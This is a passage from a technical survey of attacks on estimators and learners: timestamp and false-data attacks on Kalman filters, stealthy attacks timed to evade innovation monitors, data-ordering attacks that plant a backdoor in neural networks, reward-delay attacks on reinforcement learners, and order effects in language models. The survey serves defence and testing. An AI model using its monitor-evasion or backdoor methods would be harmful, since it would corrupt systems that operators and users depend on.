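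Jøsang and Ismail also suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction, so that a trader cannot build a reputation on trivial sales. If each of the seller's ten bad deals is worth ten times as much as a good one, the rating after a good spell is about 0.22, even if the system uses the same forgetting rate for good and bad conduct.

### Predicting and updating in a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter uses an explicit model of how the quantity moves. Take a number that drifts at random, and let x̂ be the current estimate and P its variance. Between readings the number changes by a random amount with variance Q, and each reading y has noise with variance R. The filter alternates between two steps:

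- Predict: x̂⁻ = x̂ and P⁻ = P + Q
- Update: x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(y − x̂⁻) and P = (1 − K)P⁻, where K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R)

The innovation is the difference y − x̂⁻ between the reading and the prediction. The gain K is the share of the innovation that the filter adds to its estimate. If the noise is Gaussian and the model is correct, these steps apply Bayes' rule exactly.

When Q is R/90, the gain settles at 0.1, and each new estimate is then 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the new reading, just as with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Choosing a forgetting factor therefore means assuming a rate of drift. A designer can compare that rate with how fast the quantity moves to avoid forgetting faster than necessary.

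The gain also depends on how long the filter has been without data, because P grows by Q at every step without a reading. If the next reading comes 50 steps after the last one, its gain is 0.40 instead of 0.10. The larger gain is right after an ordinary outage, but an adversary who can see the readings can exploit it by blocking the stream for a while and then letting through a genuine reading whose random error happens to be large and in the desired direction. That reading moves the estimate four times as far as it otherwise would. Capping the gain after an unexplained gap limits the damage, but the filter then recovers more slowly from ordinary outages.

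### How a false date becomes a false measurement

For a moving object, the predict step also moves the estimate forward. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, it adds 20 · Δt metres, where Δt is the elapsed time in seconds, calculated from the time-stamps. If an adversary gives a genuine position reading a time-stamp 0.1 seconds too late, the reading is 2 metres behind the car's position at the stamped time. This has the same effect on the filter as subtracting 2 metres from a correctly stamped reading.

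The size of the error is the car's speed multiplied by the shift in time, so re-stamping does the most harm when the car is moving fast and none when it is parked. More generally, an adversary who can alter timestamps gains most when the quantity is changing quickly.

*A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems* (Lu and Niu, 2015) cites an earlier finding that the effect of a single false value in a Kalman filter fades to nothing, whereas continuous falsification leads to a steady error. The same holds for false timestamps. If the filter is given the car's speed and has a gain of 0.1, one reading stamped 0.1 seconds late moves the estimated position by 0.2 metres, and only 0.07 metres of this error remain after ten more readings. If every reading is stamped 0.1 seconds late, the error approaches 2 metres and stays there.

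By that point the innovations look normal again. The filter's predicted position is 2 metres behind the car's true position, and each new reading is consistent with that prediction. As long as the speed is constant, the defender can't detect the error from these readings alone. The defender needs a second clock, or a sensor whose timing the adversary doesn't control.

### Combining sensors when an adversary controls some of them

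Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Filtering against Spatio-Temporal False Data Attacks under Asynchronous Sampling*, design a filter for this situation. Their sensors take readings at irregular times, independently of one another, so each message consists of the sensor's number, a time-stamp and a value. An adversary controls a fixed set of at most p sensors, and the defender doesn't know which ones. For these sensors the adversary can:

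- change the value of a reading
- change its time-stamp
- block it
- invent an entirely new one

Changing a stamp and blocking a reading are timing attacks, while the other two are tampering. Li and colleagues show that all four add an error to the affected sensor's contribution to the estimate. They treat a blocked reading as one with an infinitely late stamp. A defence against false values can therefore also handle false stamps and missing readings.

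The defence works only if the defender can determine the full state of the system after removing any 2p sensors, where p is the number the adversary controls. Otherwise, two different states could produce identical readings on all but 2p sensors. The adversary could then make p of those sensors report the wrong state while the other p report the true one, and the defender could not tell which group was compromised. If every sensor measures the car's position directly, guarding against one compromised sensor requires three sensors in total.

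The filter keeps a separate running estimate for each sensor, so an attack on one sensor contaminates only that sensor's estimate. Li and colleagues then combine the estimates by least squares, which gives exactly the ordinary Kalman estimate if there is no attack. To secure the combination, they split each sensor's disagreement with the overall estimate into ordinary noise and a suspected attack. They penalize the noise part by its square and the attack part by γ times its absolute value (an ℓ1 penalty), where γ is a number the designer chooses.

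In a simplified example of the penalty, three equally precise sensors measure the car's position as 100, 101 and 90 metres, and γ is 2. The plain average is 97, but the secure estimate is 99.5 because the method attributes 7.5 metres of the third sensor's deviation to an attack. If the third sensor reports 0 instead of 90, the average falls to 67 but the secure estimate is still 99.5. No reading from the third sensor can move the estimate more than 1 metre from 100.5, the average of the other two.

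Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whatever the adversary sends, each component of the secure estimate stays within a fixed distance of the value that a Kalman filter would have reached without an attack. That distance depends on γ. With γ = 10, the third sensor in the example could move the estimate by up to 5 metres. But if γ is too small, the method will mistake ordinary noise for an attack, and its estimate will be worse than the Kalman filter's when there is no adversary.

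The method was tested on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model of a small power grid, with 28 unknown quantities and 42 sensors. The simulated adversary used all four attacks at once, each on a different sensor, and shifted time-stamps by 0.01 to 0.05 seconds. The ordinary Kalman filter's error became very large. The secure estimate stayed close to the attack-free one, and its error stayed below the theoretical limit. It was also more accurate than an existing robust Kalman filter.

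The test does not show how much of the ordinary filter's error came from the false time-stamps, because the four attacks ran together. Li and colleagues also did not demonstrate a single value of γ that is both optimal without an attack and secure under one. In a separate run without an attack, γ = 400 reproduced the Kalman estimate and γ = 2 did not, but the run with the attacks used γ = 2.

The theorem assumes that the adversary controls at most p sensors. If all the sensors get their time from the same source, an adversary who corrupts that source controls every time-stamp, and adding spare sensors does not help.

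### Shifting the sensors' clocks

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2019), in *Time Synchronization Attack and Countermeasure for Multi-System Scheduling in Remote Estimation*, study an adversary who corrupts a shared source of time with false GPS signals, shifting sensors' clocks without touching the sensors or their data. Each sensor in their model measures a different process and sends its estimates over a shared radio channel. If two sensors transmit in the same time slot, both packets are lost. Without an attack, the best schedule has exactly one sensor transmitting in each slot.

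This schedule depends on synchronised clocks. With three sensors that take turns, moving one clock by a single slot makes that sensor collide with another every time it transmits, so the remote estimator never receives data from either again. If the adversary knows nothing about the schedule and shifts each clock at random by zero, one or two slots, at least two sensors collide permanently in 21 of the 27 possible cases.

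The processes in the model are unstable, so small deviations grow over time, and uncertainty grows with them unless new measurements arrive. Guo and colleagues prove that random shifts make the expected error grow without limit. In their simulation of three processes, when a sensor is silenced, its error variance eventually doubles about every 12 steps for the fastest-growing process and every 35 for the slowest.

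The attack destroys information without creating a false belief, because the remote estimator detects that no packet has arrived and increases its error variance accordingly, and the collisions are unrelated to what the packets contain. Users who check that variance will see that the estimate has become useless, but they may miss this if they look only at the estimate.

Their countermeasure is a set of schedules that guarantee each sensor the same number of successful transmissions per period, however the adversary shifts the clocks. For two sensors, one can transmit in every second slot while the other alternates between two slots on and two slots off:

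- Sensor 1: 0 1 0 1
- Sensor 2: 0 0 1 1

A 1 marks a transmission. Sensor 2 transmits in two consecutive slots, and sensor 1 always transmits in exactly one of them. So in every four slots, each sensor loses one packet and delivers one, whatever the shift.

These schedules lower the rate of successful transmissions even when nobody is attacking. Two sensors with synchronised clocks could each use half of the slots, but under these schedules each gets only a quarter. With three sensors, each one's share falls from a third to an eighth if each transmits half of the time. Guo and colleagues simulated this arrangement and one in which each sensor transmits a third of the time. The second gets slightly more packets through, 4 in every 27 slots for each sensor, but it had a larger error because its successful packets can be unevenly spaced.

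In both cases, the error stayed bounded under attack, while under the ordinary schedule it grew exponentially. But a bounded error can still be enormous. With ten sensors that each transmit half of the time, each sensor delivers one packet in 1,024 slots. During that wait, the error variance of the fastest process in the simulation would grow by a factor of more than 10²⁶. The theorem also assumes that each clock's shift is fixed, so it doesn't cover an adversary who keeps changing the shifts.

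### What a monitor can detect when tampering is timed

A defender can also monitor the innovations for signs of an attack. Two recent papers examine how well this works when an attacker chooses when to falsify data, so the damage they report comes from the false values as well as the timing.

*Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) places the adversary on the link between a sensor and a remote estimator. The adversary can read the innovations that the sensor sends and replace a limited share of them. It doesn't know the system's model, the filter's settings or which alarm the defender uses. In the paper's simulations, replacing 2% of the packets raised the estimator's mean squared error to 1.75 times its normal level, and replacing half of them raised it to between five and six times the normal level.

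Many common alarms are useless against this adversary because they react to the size of the innovations, which false data is expected to increase. Ud din and colleagues prove that the attack can leave everything such an alarm measures unchanged, so the alarm goes off just as often with the attack as without it. They confirmed this with seven detectors.

Other tests use the sequence of innovations. If a Kalman filter has the right model, its innovations are uncorrelated over time, so a whiteness test raises an alarm when it finds correlation between successive ones. A sign-balance test checks whether positive and negative innovations are about equally common. When the noise is Gaussian, the altered stream has exactly the same probability distribution as a genuine one, so no test of the received innovations alone, including these two, can detect the attack better than chance.

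Real noise is often not Gaussian. The simulations also included noise with occasional large errors. Under this noise, a whiteness test on 5,000 innovations with a 1% false alarm rate detected the attack every time when the adversary altered 2% of the packets, but only 11% of the time when the adversary altered half of them. A larger attack is therefore not necessarily easier to detect.

*When Stealth Requires Memory* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026), a follow-up, considers an adversary who expects a whiteness test and times the attack to evade it. With a budget of 2% of the packets, this timing reduced the detection rate from 100% to 1.4%, barely above the false alarm rate. Across all the budgets tested, the adversary kept 80% to 96% of the damage and reduced the detection rate by a factor of 2.3 to 71. These figures are for a test that compares each innovation only with the next one. A test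 that covers longer intervals might do better, but the paper does not report detection rates for one.

In the follow-up, the adversary who chose when to alter 2% of the packets did almost 15 times as much damage, by the paper's measure, as one who altered the same number at random moments, with nearly the same chance of detection. The number of packets an adversary can alter is therefore a poor guide to the damage if the adversary can also choose which ones.

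It makes sense for a defender to test both the size and the sequence of innovations, since each test can catch attacks that the other misses. A sign-balance test is also useful against pure timing attacks. If an adversary withholds every reading below the filter's prediction, all the innovations the filter computes are positive, even though each reading is genuine and may be of ordinary size.

A stream that passes these tests may still have been manipulated. Authenticating each packet prevents the replacement attack considered in both papers, and an independent sensor gives the defender data to compare with the stream. Statistical tests are also slow. The truck in the follow-up's data recorded ten readings per second, so collecting 5,000 innovations takes more than eight minutes. An adversary who wants to influence only one decision may have finished by then.

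## Testing learners whose result depends on the order of the data

A forgetting factor deliberately makes the result depend on the order of the data, but this dependence can also arise unintentionally when the quantity being estimated is fixed. Exact updating gives the same posterior in any order, but it often takes too much computation, so many programs simplify the posterior at every step. The information lost in each simplification depends on which reports have arrived so far, so an adversary who can only reorder the reports can still change the final result.

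### Dropping a candidate too early

Suppose a learner considers nine possible values for a coin's share of heads, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and starts with equal belief in each. To save computing time, it permanently drops any value whose probability falls below 1%. The coin comes up heads ten times and tails ten times, and an adversary delivers all the heads first.

The second head eliminates 0.1, and the next three heads eliminate 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in turn. The seventh head lowers the probability of candidate 0.5 to 0.97%, so the learner drops it too. Only 0.6 to 0.9 are left when the tails begin. The tails favour 0.6, but they can't restore an eliminated candidate.

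| Order of the 20 reports | Candidates left at the end | Estimated share of heads | Belief that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, then ten tails | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Ten tails, then ten heads | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Alternating, starting with heads | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Any order, with exact updating | All nine | 0.50 | 31% |

The exact posterior gives 0.5 a probability of 37%, more than any other candidate. The learner that received the heads first gives it zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.045. Even a thousand more tails would not bring this learner's estimate below 0.6, so the damage is permanent even though every report has arrived, unlike the error from a delay, which the late report eventually corrects.

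Lowering the threshold gives only limited protection. With a threshold of 0.1%, the same ten heads and ten tails give an estimate of 0.56. But each head multiplies the odds of 0.9 relative to 0.5 by 1.8, so the adversary needs only about four more heads to offset a threshold ten times lower. Twelve heads followed by twelve tails bring the estimate back to 0.62.

Particle filters, which are popular when the posterior has no convenient formula, can fail in the same way. *Linking Path-Dependent and Stochastic Volatility Models* (2025) explains that they replace the full distribution with finitely many point masses, called particles. A typical particle filter regularly draws a new set of particles from the old one, so probable values get several copies and improbable ones may get none. A value with probability w gets no copies with probability (1 − w)ᴺ, where N is the number of particles, so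 there is no sharp threshold. With 100 particles, a value at 1% disappears 37% of the time.

If the quantity moves, random movement spreads the particles out again and can refill the gap. A fixed quantity has no such movement, so a common remedy is to add a little artificially. But this makes the filter discount old reports, so order matters for a different reason.

### Squeezing the posterior into a simple shape

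Other methods keep a smooth distribution but restrict it to a convenient family, such as the normal distributions. After every report, assumed-density filtering multiplies its current approximation by the new likelihood, then replaces the result with the closest member of the family, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the normal family, this step keeps the mean and variance and discards everything else.

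*Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) uses the example of a sensor whose readings are sometimes clutter, unrelated to the quantity x. The filter uses its current estimate of x to calculate how likely each reading is to be clutter, so the order of the readings changes how much weight each one gets.

In a small numerical example, suppose half of the readings are clutter with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the other half equal x plus noise with standard deviation 1. The prior for x has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The filter receives five readings of 4, then five of −4. After the first five, its posterior is concentrated near 4, so it treats every later reading as clutter and its final estimate is 3.96. Reversing the order gives −3.96. The exact posterior has two equal peaks, near 4 and −4, and a mean of 0.

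An adversary cannot assume that the first readings will always have the most influence. With only one reading of each kind, 4 followed by −4 leaves the filter at −1.04, because squeezing the posterior has weakened the effect of the first reading but not yet that of the second. A defender therefore has to test an estimator in both directions and with runs of different lengths.

The filter also understates its uncertainty. After the five readings of 4 and five of −4, it reports a standard deviation of about 1, while the exact posterior's is about 4. *Bayesian Conditional Density Filtering* (2014) warns that assumed-density approximations severely underestimate uncertainty even in fairly standard settings. A user who relies on the reported uncertainty to detect a bad estimate may therefore miss it.

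*Streaming Variational Inference for Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2014) uses assumed-density filtering to sort a stream of observations into groups. After each observation, its approximation can treat the group memberships as independent. In the exact posterior they are dependent, since a later observation may show that two earlier ones belong together. Discarding this dependence loses information that the method might need to revise its early groupings.

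According to *Expectation Propagation* (2014), the weakness of assumed-density filtering is that its result depends on the order of the data. Expectation propagation is the standard fix. It keeps a separate approximate term for each report and revisits the terms repeatedly, so early reports are reconsidered in light of later ones. However, the learner must store its data and, as *Fast Approximate Bayesian Contextual Cold Start Learning (FAB-COST)* (2020) notes, make several passes through all of it, which may be impractical for a live stream. According to *Linking Path-Dependent and Stochastic Volatility Models*, no universal theory bounds the error of assumed-density filters, although bounds exist for some particular ones. For most estimators, the effect of order can only be determined by measuring it.

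### Reordering the training data of neural networks

Much of the experimental work on hostile ordering concerns neural networks. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), divides the data into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, which shows how the error changes with each of the network's parameters, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through the data is called an epoch. Starting from parameters θ₁ with step size η, an epoch ends at approximately

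θ₁ − η · Σⱼ gⱼ + η² · Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ

Here gⱼ is the gradient for batch j, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with those that came before it, so it depends on the order. In the simplest case, a learner estimates an average by moving a tenth of the way towards each new report. This is SGD, and it is equivalent to using a forgetting factor of 0.9.

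*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) examines how much damage an attacker could do through that second sum. The attacker operates within the data supply, for instance in the operating system, the disk or the software that is supposed to pick batches at random. It cannot see the network being trained and knows nothing about the data in advance. During the first epoch, it records the data and trains a small network of its own on them. After that, it ranks the data by its own network's errors and supplies them in a harmful order, such as from smallest error to largest.

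They tested two versions of the attack. Reordering changes the sequence of the batches but not their contents. Regrouping, which they call reshuffling, moves individual items between batches so that each batch becomes an unrepresentative sample. The table gives the accuracy on new data at each network's best epoch, across several batch sizes and attack orders. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG News contains news articles.

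| Dataset | No attack | Reordering recorded batches | Reordering fresh batches every epoch | Regrouping recorded items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90–91% | 75–80% | 89–90% | 11–31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74–76% | 50–56% | 72–75% | 10–31% |
| AG News | 89–91% | 89–92% | 89–91% | 50–89% |

Shumailov and colleagues put the loss of accuracy from reordering at 15% or less, but their detailed results include losses of up to 25 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Reordering may not explain all of that loss. When the attacker used recorded batches, the network saw the same groupings in every epoch, with the same random crops and rotations of each photograph. When the attacker used fresh batches, reordering lowered accuracy by about 3 points at most. Training on the recorded batches in random order would show how much of the damage came from the lack of variety, but the table of results does not include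 such a run.

Regrouping did far more damage. On the photographs, accuracy fell to roughly the level of random guessing in nearly all later epochs, and it was highest in the first epoch, when the attacker was only observing. Supplying fresh data every epoch did not reliably prevent this. A brief attack could also have a lasting effect. Reordering the batches during the tenth epoch alone left one network about 3 percentage points less accurate at the hundredth.

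In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Attackers usually do this by adding doctored images to the training data, but the researchers instead searched for batches of ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of doctored ones. With a large, flag-like pattern, an attacker who could see the network got the chosen answer for 91% of images containing it in the best configuration, and one who could not see the network got 68%, compared with about 10% without an attack. A less conspicuous pattern of white lines worked much less well, with rates of 22–34% for the attacker who could see the network and 16–18% for the one who could not.

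This backdoor is only partly a timing attack, because the attacker has to repeat some images and leave others out as well as choose their order. Every image that the network saw would still pass a check for whether it is genuine, so the experiment matters to anyone who relies on that check alone.

A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, moved 100 of the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in MNIST to the start of training. They chose images that would push one layer of the network towards a state in which its units output zero and stop learning. Accuracy after five epochs was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% without the attack. Each figure comes from a single run, and moving 50 images did less harm than moving 20, so some of the difference could be chance. The attacker had full access to the network. Adding 200 artificial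 images did about ten times as much damage in most conditions, even though the learner shuffled the data in that case.

Shumailov and colleagues compare SGD with cryptography, because both rely on randomness that somebody else may control. They advise developers to be able to show the source of the randomness that selects their batches. One way is for the trainer to draw a random order after the dataset is final and then check that every item arrives in its assigned place.

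### Delaying rewards in reinforcement learning

An adversary can also exploit timing when a learner has to match two streams, such as its own actions and the rewards that they earn. Q-learning, a common method of learning by trial and error, keeps a number Q(s, a) for the total future reward it expects from action a in situation s. After each step it moves this number towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

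where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor below one. The formula assumes that r belongs to the action just taken.

*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks on learners that play the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Each learner treats the reward it receives as the result of its latest action. The attacker breaks this link by controlling the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs. The attacker can read the learner's memory and can delay a reward by up to eight steps or drop it, but cannot change its value.

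The learner failed to learn either game, scoring close to −21 in Pong, the worst possible score, and close to 0 in Breakout. Releasing stored rewards at random or delaying them all by eight steps worked about as well as a strategy the attacker had learned, so the attacker needed little skill. Doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps made little difference. The attack also ruined the play of a learner that had already been trained to play well.

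Sarkar and colleagues then tried a simple defence, in which secure time-stamps let the learner reject rewards that arrived out of sequence. The attacker could then only drop rewards or shift them later, but the score in Pong was still close to −20.

Data can arrive in the correct order and still mislead a learner. For example, suppose a learner alternately presses a left and a right button, and only the right one produces a reward. If every reward arrives one step late, the learner receives it just after pressing left. The rewards are genuine and in the right order, but the learner concludes that the left button produces them and the right one doesn't. To prevent this, each reward must be labeled with the action that earned it, and the learner must wait for the matching reward before updating.

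Teaching the learner a specific bad habit was harder than stopping it from learning. Sarkar and colleagues wanted it to stay still when a well-trained player would move. Random delays achieved this no more often than chance, while the planned attacks did much better. An audit that checks only for sophisticated manipulation would miss the simplest attack, which is to stop learning with random delays. Ordinary scheduling faults might do similar harm without an adversary.

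### How far these results apply to Bayesian estimators

Neither SGD nor Q-learning, as used in these experiments, is a Bayesian estimator. SGD produces one set of parameters without a prior or a posterior, and the Q-learner keeps a single expected reward for each action, with no measure of its uncertainty. The losses in accuracy and the game scores therefore do not predict how far a posterior would move.

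The experiments on SGD show that controlling the data supply can be enough for an attack, even if the attacker must build a rough copy of the learner. An attacker could use the same approach against a particle filter or an assumed-density filter. The approach would fail against exact updating in a static model if every item still arrived exactly once.

Exact updating does not protect against misplaced rewards. A Bayesian learner that credits each payment to the latest button press would reach the same wrong conclusion about the two buttons, and would become more certain of it with every payment. The error comes from its likelihood, which does not allow for late payments. In this respect, the attack resembles putting a false timestamp on a car's position reading. If the learner can match each reward to the action that earned it, the only problem left is missing reports, as in the bandits with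 reward-dependent delay.

### Order effects in language models

Some organisations now use language models to estimate probabilities from evidence. These models process all the evidence as one text, rather than carrying a posterior from step to step as a coin learner does, and their answers can depend on where each item appears in the text.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of evidence affects language models' stated belief in biological hypotheses. They placed one persuasive experimental result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and kept the other nine results, all neutral, in the same order. They compared the stated belief when the persuasive result came first with the average for the three later positions.

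The difference is measured in decibans, where one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The largest shift, 1.01 decibans, came from a classifier trained for the task and would turn a belief of 50% into 56%. Claude Opus 5 had a shift of −0.27, so evidence counted slightly more when it came later. That shift would turn 50% into about 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol had no detectable shift. In both pairs of models that allowed the comparison, letting the model reason in writing before it answered moved the effect about half a deciban towards later evidence.

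These effects are small and would change a decision only when the belief was already near a threshold. But the test moved only one item among neutral ones, whereas an adversary could rearrange all the evidence. The classifier with the largest order effect also made the most accurate forecasts overall, so a good forecasting record does not show that order is harmless.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, shuffled the eight worked examples that preceded each of 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The probability that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned to the correct answer had an average standard deviation of 0.016 across orders. Reordering seldom changed which answer the model ranked highest. Averaging the model's probabilities over 16 orders gave the wrong answer to 359 questions, but for 40 of these the model ranked the correct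 answer highest under at least one order. An adversary who could try many orders and pick one would therefore have more influence than one would expect from the average variation.

Chlon and colleagues trace the effect to the part of the model that encodes each word's position. Small models they trained without any such encoding gave the same prediction in every order, to within rounding error. Most users can't rebuild their model, but they can average its answers over several random orders. The researchers stress that averaging is valid only if order carries no information. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, removing position information raised the model's prediction loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

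*Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave the same observations in different orders to a language model and, as a control, to a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for estimating an unknown function. The Gaussian process always reached the same final state, but the language model did not. When uninformative observations came first, the language model also stayed confident for longer while hardly updating.

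### A shuffle test

A defender can measure order dependence with recorded data and no knowledge of the estimator's internals. The test suits any estimator that should not care about order:

1. Choose a fixed set of reports, small enough to compute the exact posterior if possible. Keep each report whole, so that a reward stays with its action and a measurement with its date.
2. Run the estimator many times in a single order. Particle filters and language models have random elements, and this shows how much the result varies without any change of order.
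3. Run it in at least 100 random orders. Add some hostile ones, such as all the reports that raise the estimate followed by all those that lower it, and the reverse. Repeat these with runs of several lengths, and try the most influential report at the beginning, middle and end.
4. Record the final estimate, its standard deviation and the probability on which the decision depends.
5. Compare the largest difference between orders with the variation from step 2, with the reported standard deviation, and with the distance to the decision threshold.

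For the learner with nine candidates, the two hostile orders give estimates of 0.62 and 0.38. The gap of 0.24 is more than five times the learner's reported standard deviation, and the probability it assigns to the coin favouring heads changes from 100% under the first order to 0% under the second.

Testing only random orders could easily miss this failure. There are 184,756 ways to arrange ten heads and ten tails, and the learner wrongly drops the candidate 0.5 in only 586 of them, or about one in 315. A hundred random shuffles therefore have a 73% chance of never producing the failure. They would still reveal some milder distortions, but a defender who ran no other tests might conclude that the dropping rule was safe.

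The choice of positions in step 3 matters for a similar reason. One of the models that Igoe and colleagues trained gave extra weight to evidence at the beginning and end of the list, so comparing only the first position with the last would have shown almost no difference.

When testing a language model, the defender must also ask the questions in a fixed order. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they had to state the likelihoods before or after the prior and posterior. If the order of the questions changes along with the order of the evidence, the defender cannot tell how much each change affected the answers.

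The test has to be modified for an estimator of a quantity that changes over time. The defender should keep the event dates fixed and change only the order in which the reports arrive. An estimator that handles late reports correctly will give the same answer once it has all the reports, but one that measures each report's age from its arrival date will not.

If an estimator fails the test, the simplest repair is to store the raw reports and recompute the posterior from all of them before any important decision. Exact computation removes the dependence on order. If that requires too much computation, the defender can process the stored reports in several random orders, chosen after the reports have arrived, and compare the results. The adversary then no longer chooses the order, but it can still decide which reports are in the store when the computation starts.

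## When true statements can mislead by their order: learners that reason about mathematics

Storing every report and computing the exact posterior removes order dependence only if the learner can work out everything the reports imply. A learner that reasons about mathematics cannot do this, so whoever supplies its proofs can influence its beliefs by choosing which proof to show next.

### Being unsure of what follows

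Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a computer that we know is running a program to print whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. If we have not had time to do the calculation, we are unsure of the output, and only more calculation, not more observation, would remove that uncertainty.

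Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, so a learner that obeys this rule must be as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same reasoning, a fully coherent learner must give a probability of one to the output of any calculation that eventually finishes, as Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence*.

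No program can be that learner. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theorem is a statement that PA proves, and a refutable statement is one whose negation PA proves. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, some statements, called undecidable, are neither. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that no computable set of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a theory as rich as PA, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) contains a proof of a result of this kind.

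A natural compromise is a learner that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check, and applies Bayes' rule whenever a new proof arrives. According to *Embedded Agency*, its beliefs oscillate wildly rather than becoming steadily more sensible.

### Halving the odds with a true statement

Abram Demski, a researcher on logical uncertainty, proved that someone who chooses which theorems to show this learner, and in what order, can control the oscillation. Demski calls this person a troll. According to his follow-up, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, a troll can drive beliefs arbitrarily far up or down, as many times as they like, while saying only true things.

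The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. It assumes three things about the learner:

- **Computability:** a program can calculate its probability for any statement.
- **Propositional coherence:** its probabilities obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
- **Open-mindedness about theorems:** it gives no theorem a probability of zero.

Let x be any statement that the learner neither fully believes nor fully rejects. The troll looks for a theorem t that the learner would doubt if it assumed x, meaning that P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. The troll then announces "x implies t". This is also a theorem, because anything implies a true statement.

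The announcement rules out the case in which x is true and t is false. It leaves the cases in which x is false untouched, so the new odds of x are

P(x and t) / P(not x) = P(t | x) · P(x) / P(not x)

which is at most half of the old odds. For example, suppose that the learner gives x a probability of 0.5 and t a probability of 0.4, and treats them as independent. The case "x and not t" has a probability of 0.3. Removing it leaves 0.2 for x out of a total of 0.7, so belief in x falls to 0.29.

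The learner still satisfies all three assumptions after the update, so the troll can repeat the trick with another theorem. Ten steps lower even odds on x to at most 1 to 1,024, a belief of less than 0.1%. The troll can raise the belief in x by doing the same to "not x".

People sometimes react in a similar way. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who hears this may come to doubt the axiom. That is reasonable if they have grounds to doubt the consequence, but all the troll's consequences are provable, and the learner hasn't found the proofs.

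### Why the troll never runs out of theorems

The proof needs a suitable t at every step. Suppose some step had none. Every theorem would then have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable statement would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could therefore separate theorems from refutable statements by calculating P(s | x) for each statement s and comparing it with 1/2.

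No program that always gives an answer can do this. For any such program, we can use Gödel's method to write a statement g that means "the program answers 'refutable' when given g". If the program does answer "refutable", then g is true, and PA can prove it by tracing the program's steps. If the program answers "theorem", then g is false, and PA can refute it in the same way. The program is wrong in both cases.

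The computability assumption therefore gives the troll its supply of theorems. An uncomputable learner that already knew every theorem would assign them all probability one, so the troll could not shift its other probabilities by announcing them. If a program can only approximate the learner's probabilities, the argument still works, but with a factor slightly above one half. Propositional coherence justifies the algebra and the step from a theorem to its negation. The last assumption ensures that the learner can condition on each announcement without dividing by zero.

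Demski's own version concerns a learner that updates on "PA proves t" rather than on t itself. The conditions are more complicated, but the learner is still vulnerable. For some undecidable statements, a troll can move the learner's probability back and forth forever, coming as close as it likes to both 0 and 1. A troll can also push the learner's beliefs about many statements that PA will eventually prove or refute. This matters if someone acts on one of those beliefs before PA settles the statement.

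### What happens when the missing theorem arrives

In the numerical example, the learner's belief in x fell from 0.5 to 0.29 when it received "x implies t". If it later receives t, it rules out every case in which t is false. This leaves 0.2 for x out of a total of 0.4, so the belief returns to exactly 0.5. If the learner had received t first, its belief would have stayed at 0.5, because "x implies t" is true whenever t is true.

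The theorem about trolls is consistent with the order invariance of Bayes' rule, because the order of the two statements makes no difference once both have arrived. The troll gains by announcing the implication while holding back t. With coin tosses, this advantage would end when the last report came in. But PA has infinitely many theorems, so the troll can always find another t that the learner has not heard.

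The theorem assumes that the learner updates only on what the troll announces. A learner that also reads the troll's proof of "x implies t" may find a proof of t inside it, and can then undo the damage by updating on t as well.

### Why predicting the troll is not enough

When Demski discussed the result with colleagues, one replied that the learner's real mistake was to ignore where its information came from. If someone shows us only the blue balls from a pit, we should not conclude that most of the balls are blue. A learner that expected the troll to keep producing evidence against x would have no reason to change its mind when the evidence came. Economists give the same advice about a reporter who chooses when to report.

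Demski's answer was that prediction alone cannot rescue a computable learner. Consider a troll that goes through all the theorems of PA in a simple fixed order and announces "x implies t" for each one. After n announcements, the odds of x have been multiplied by

P(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ | x)

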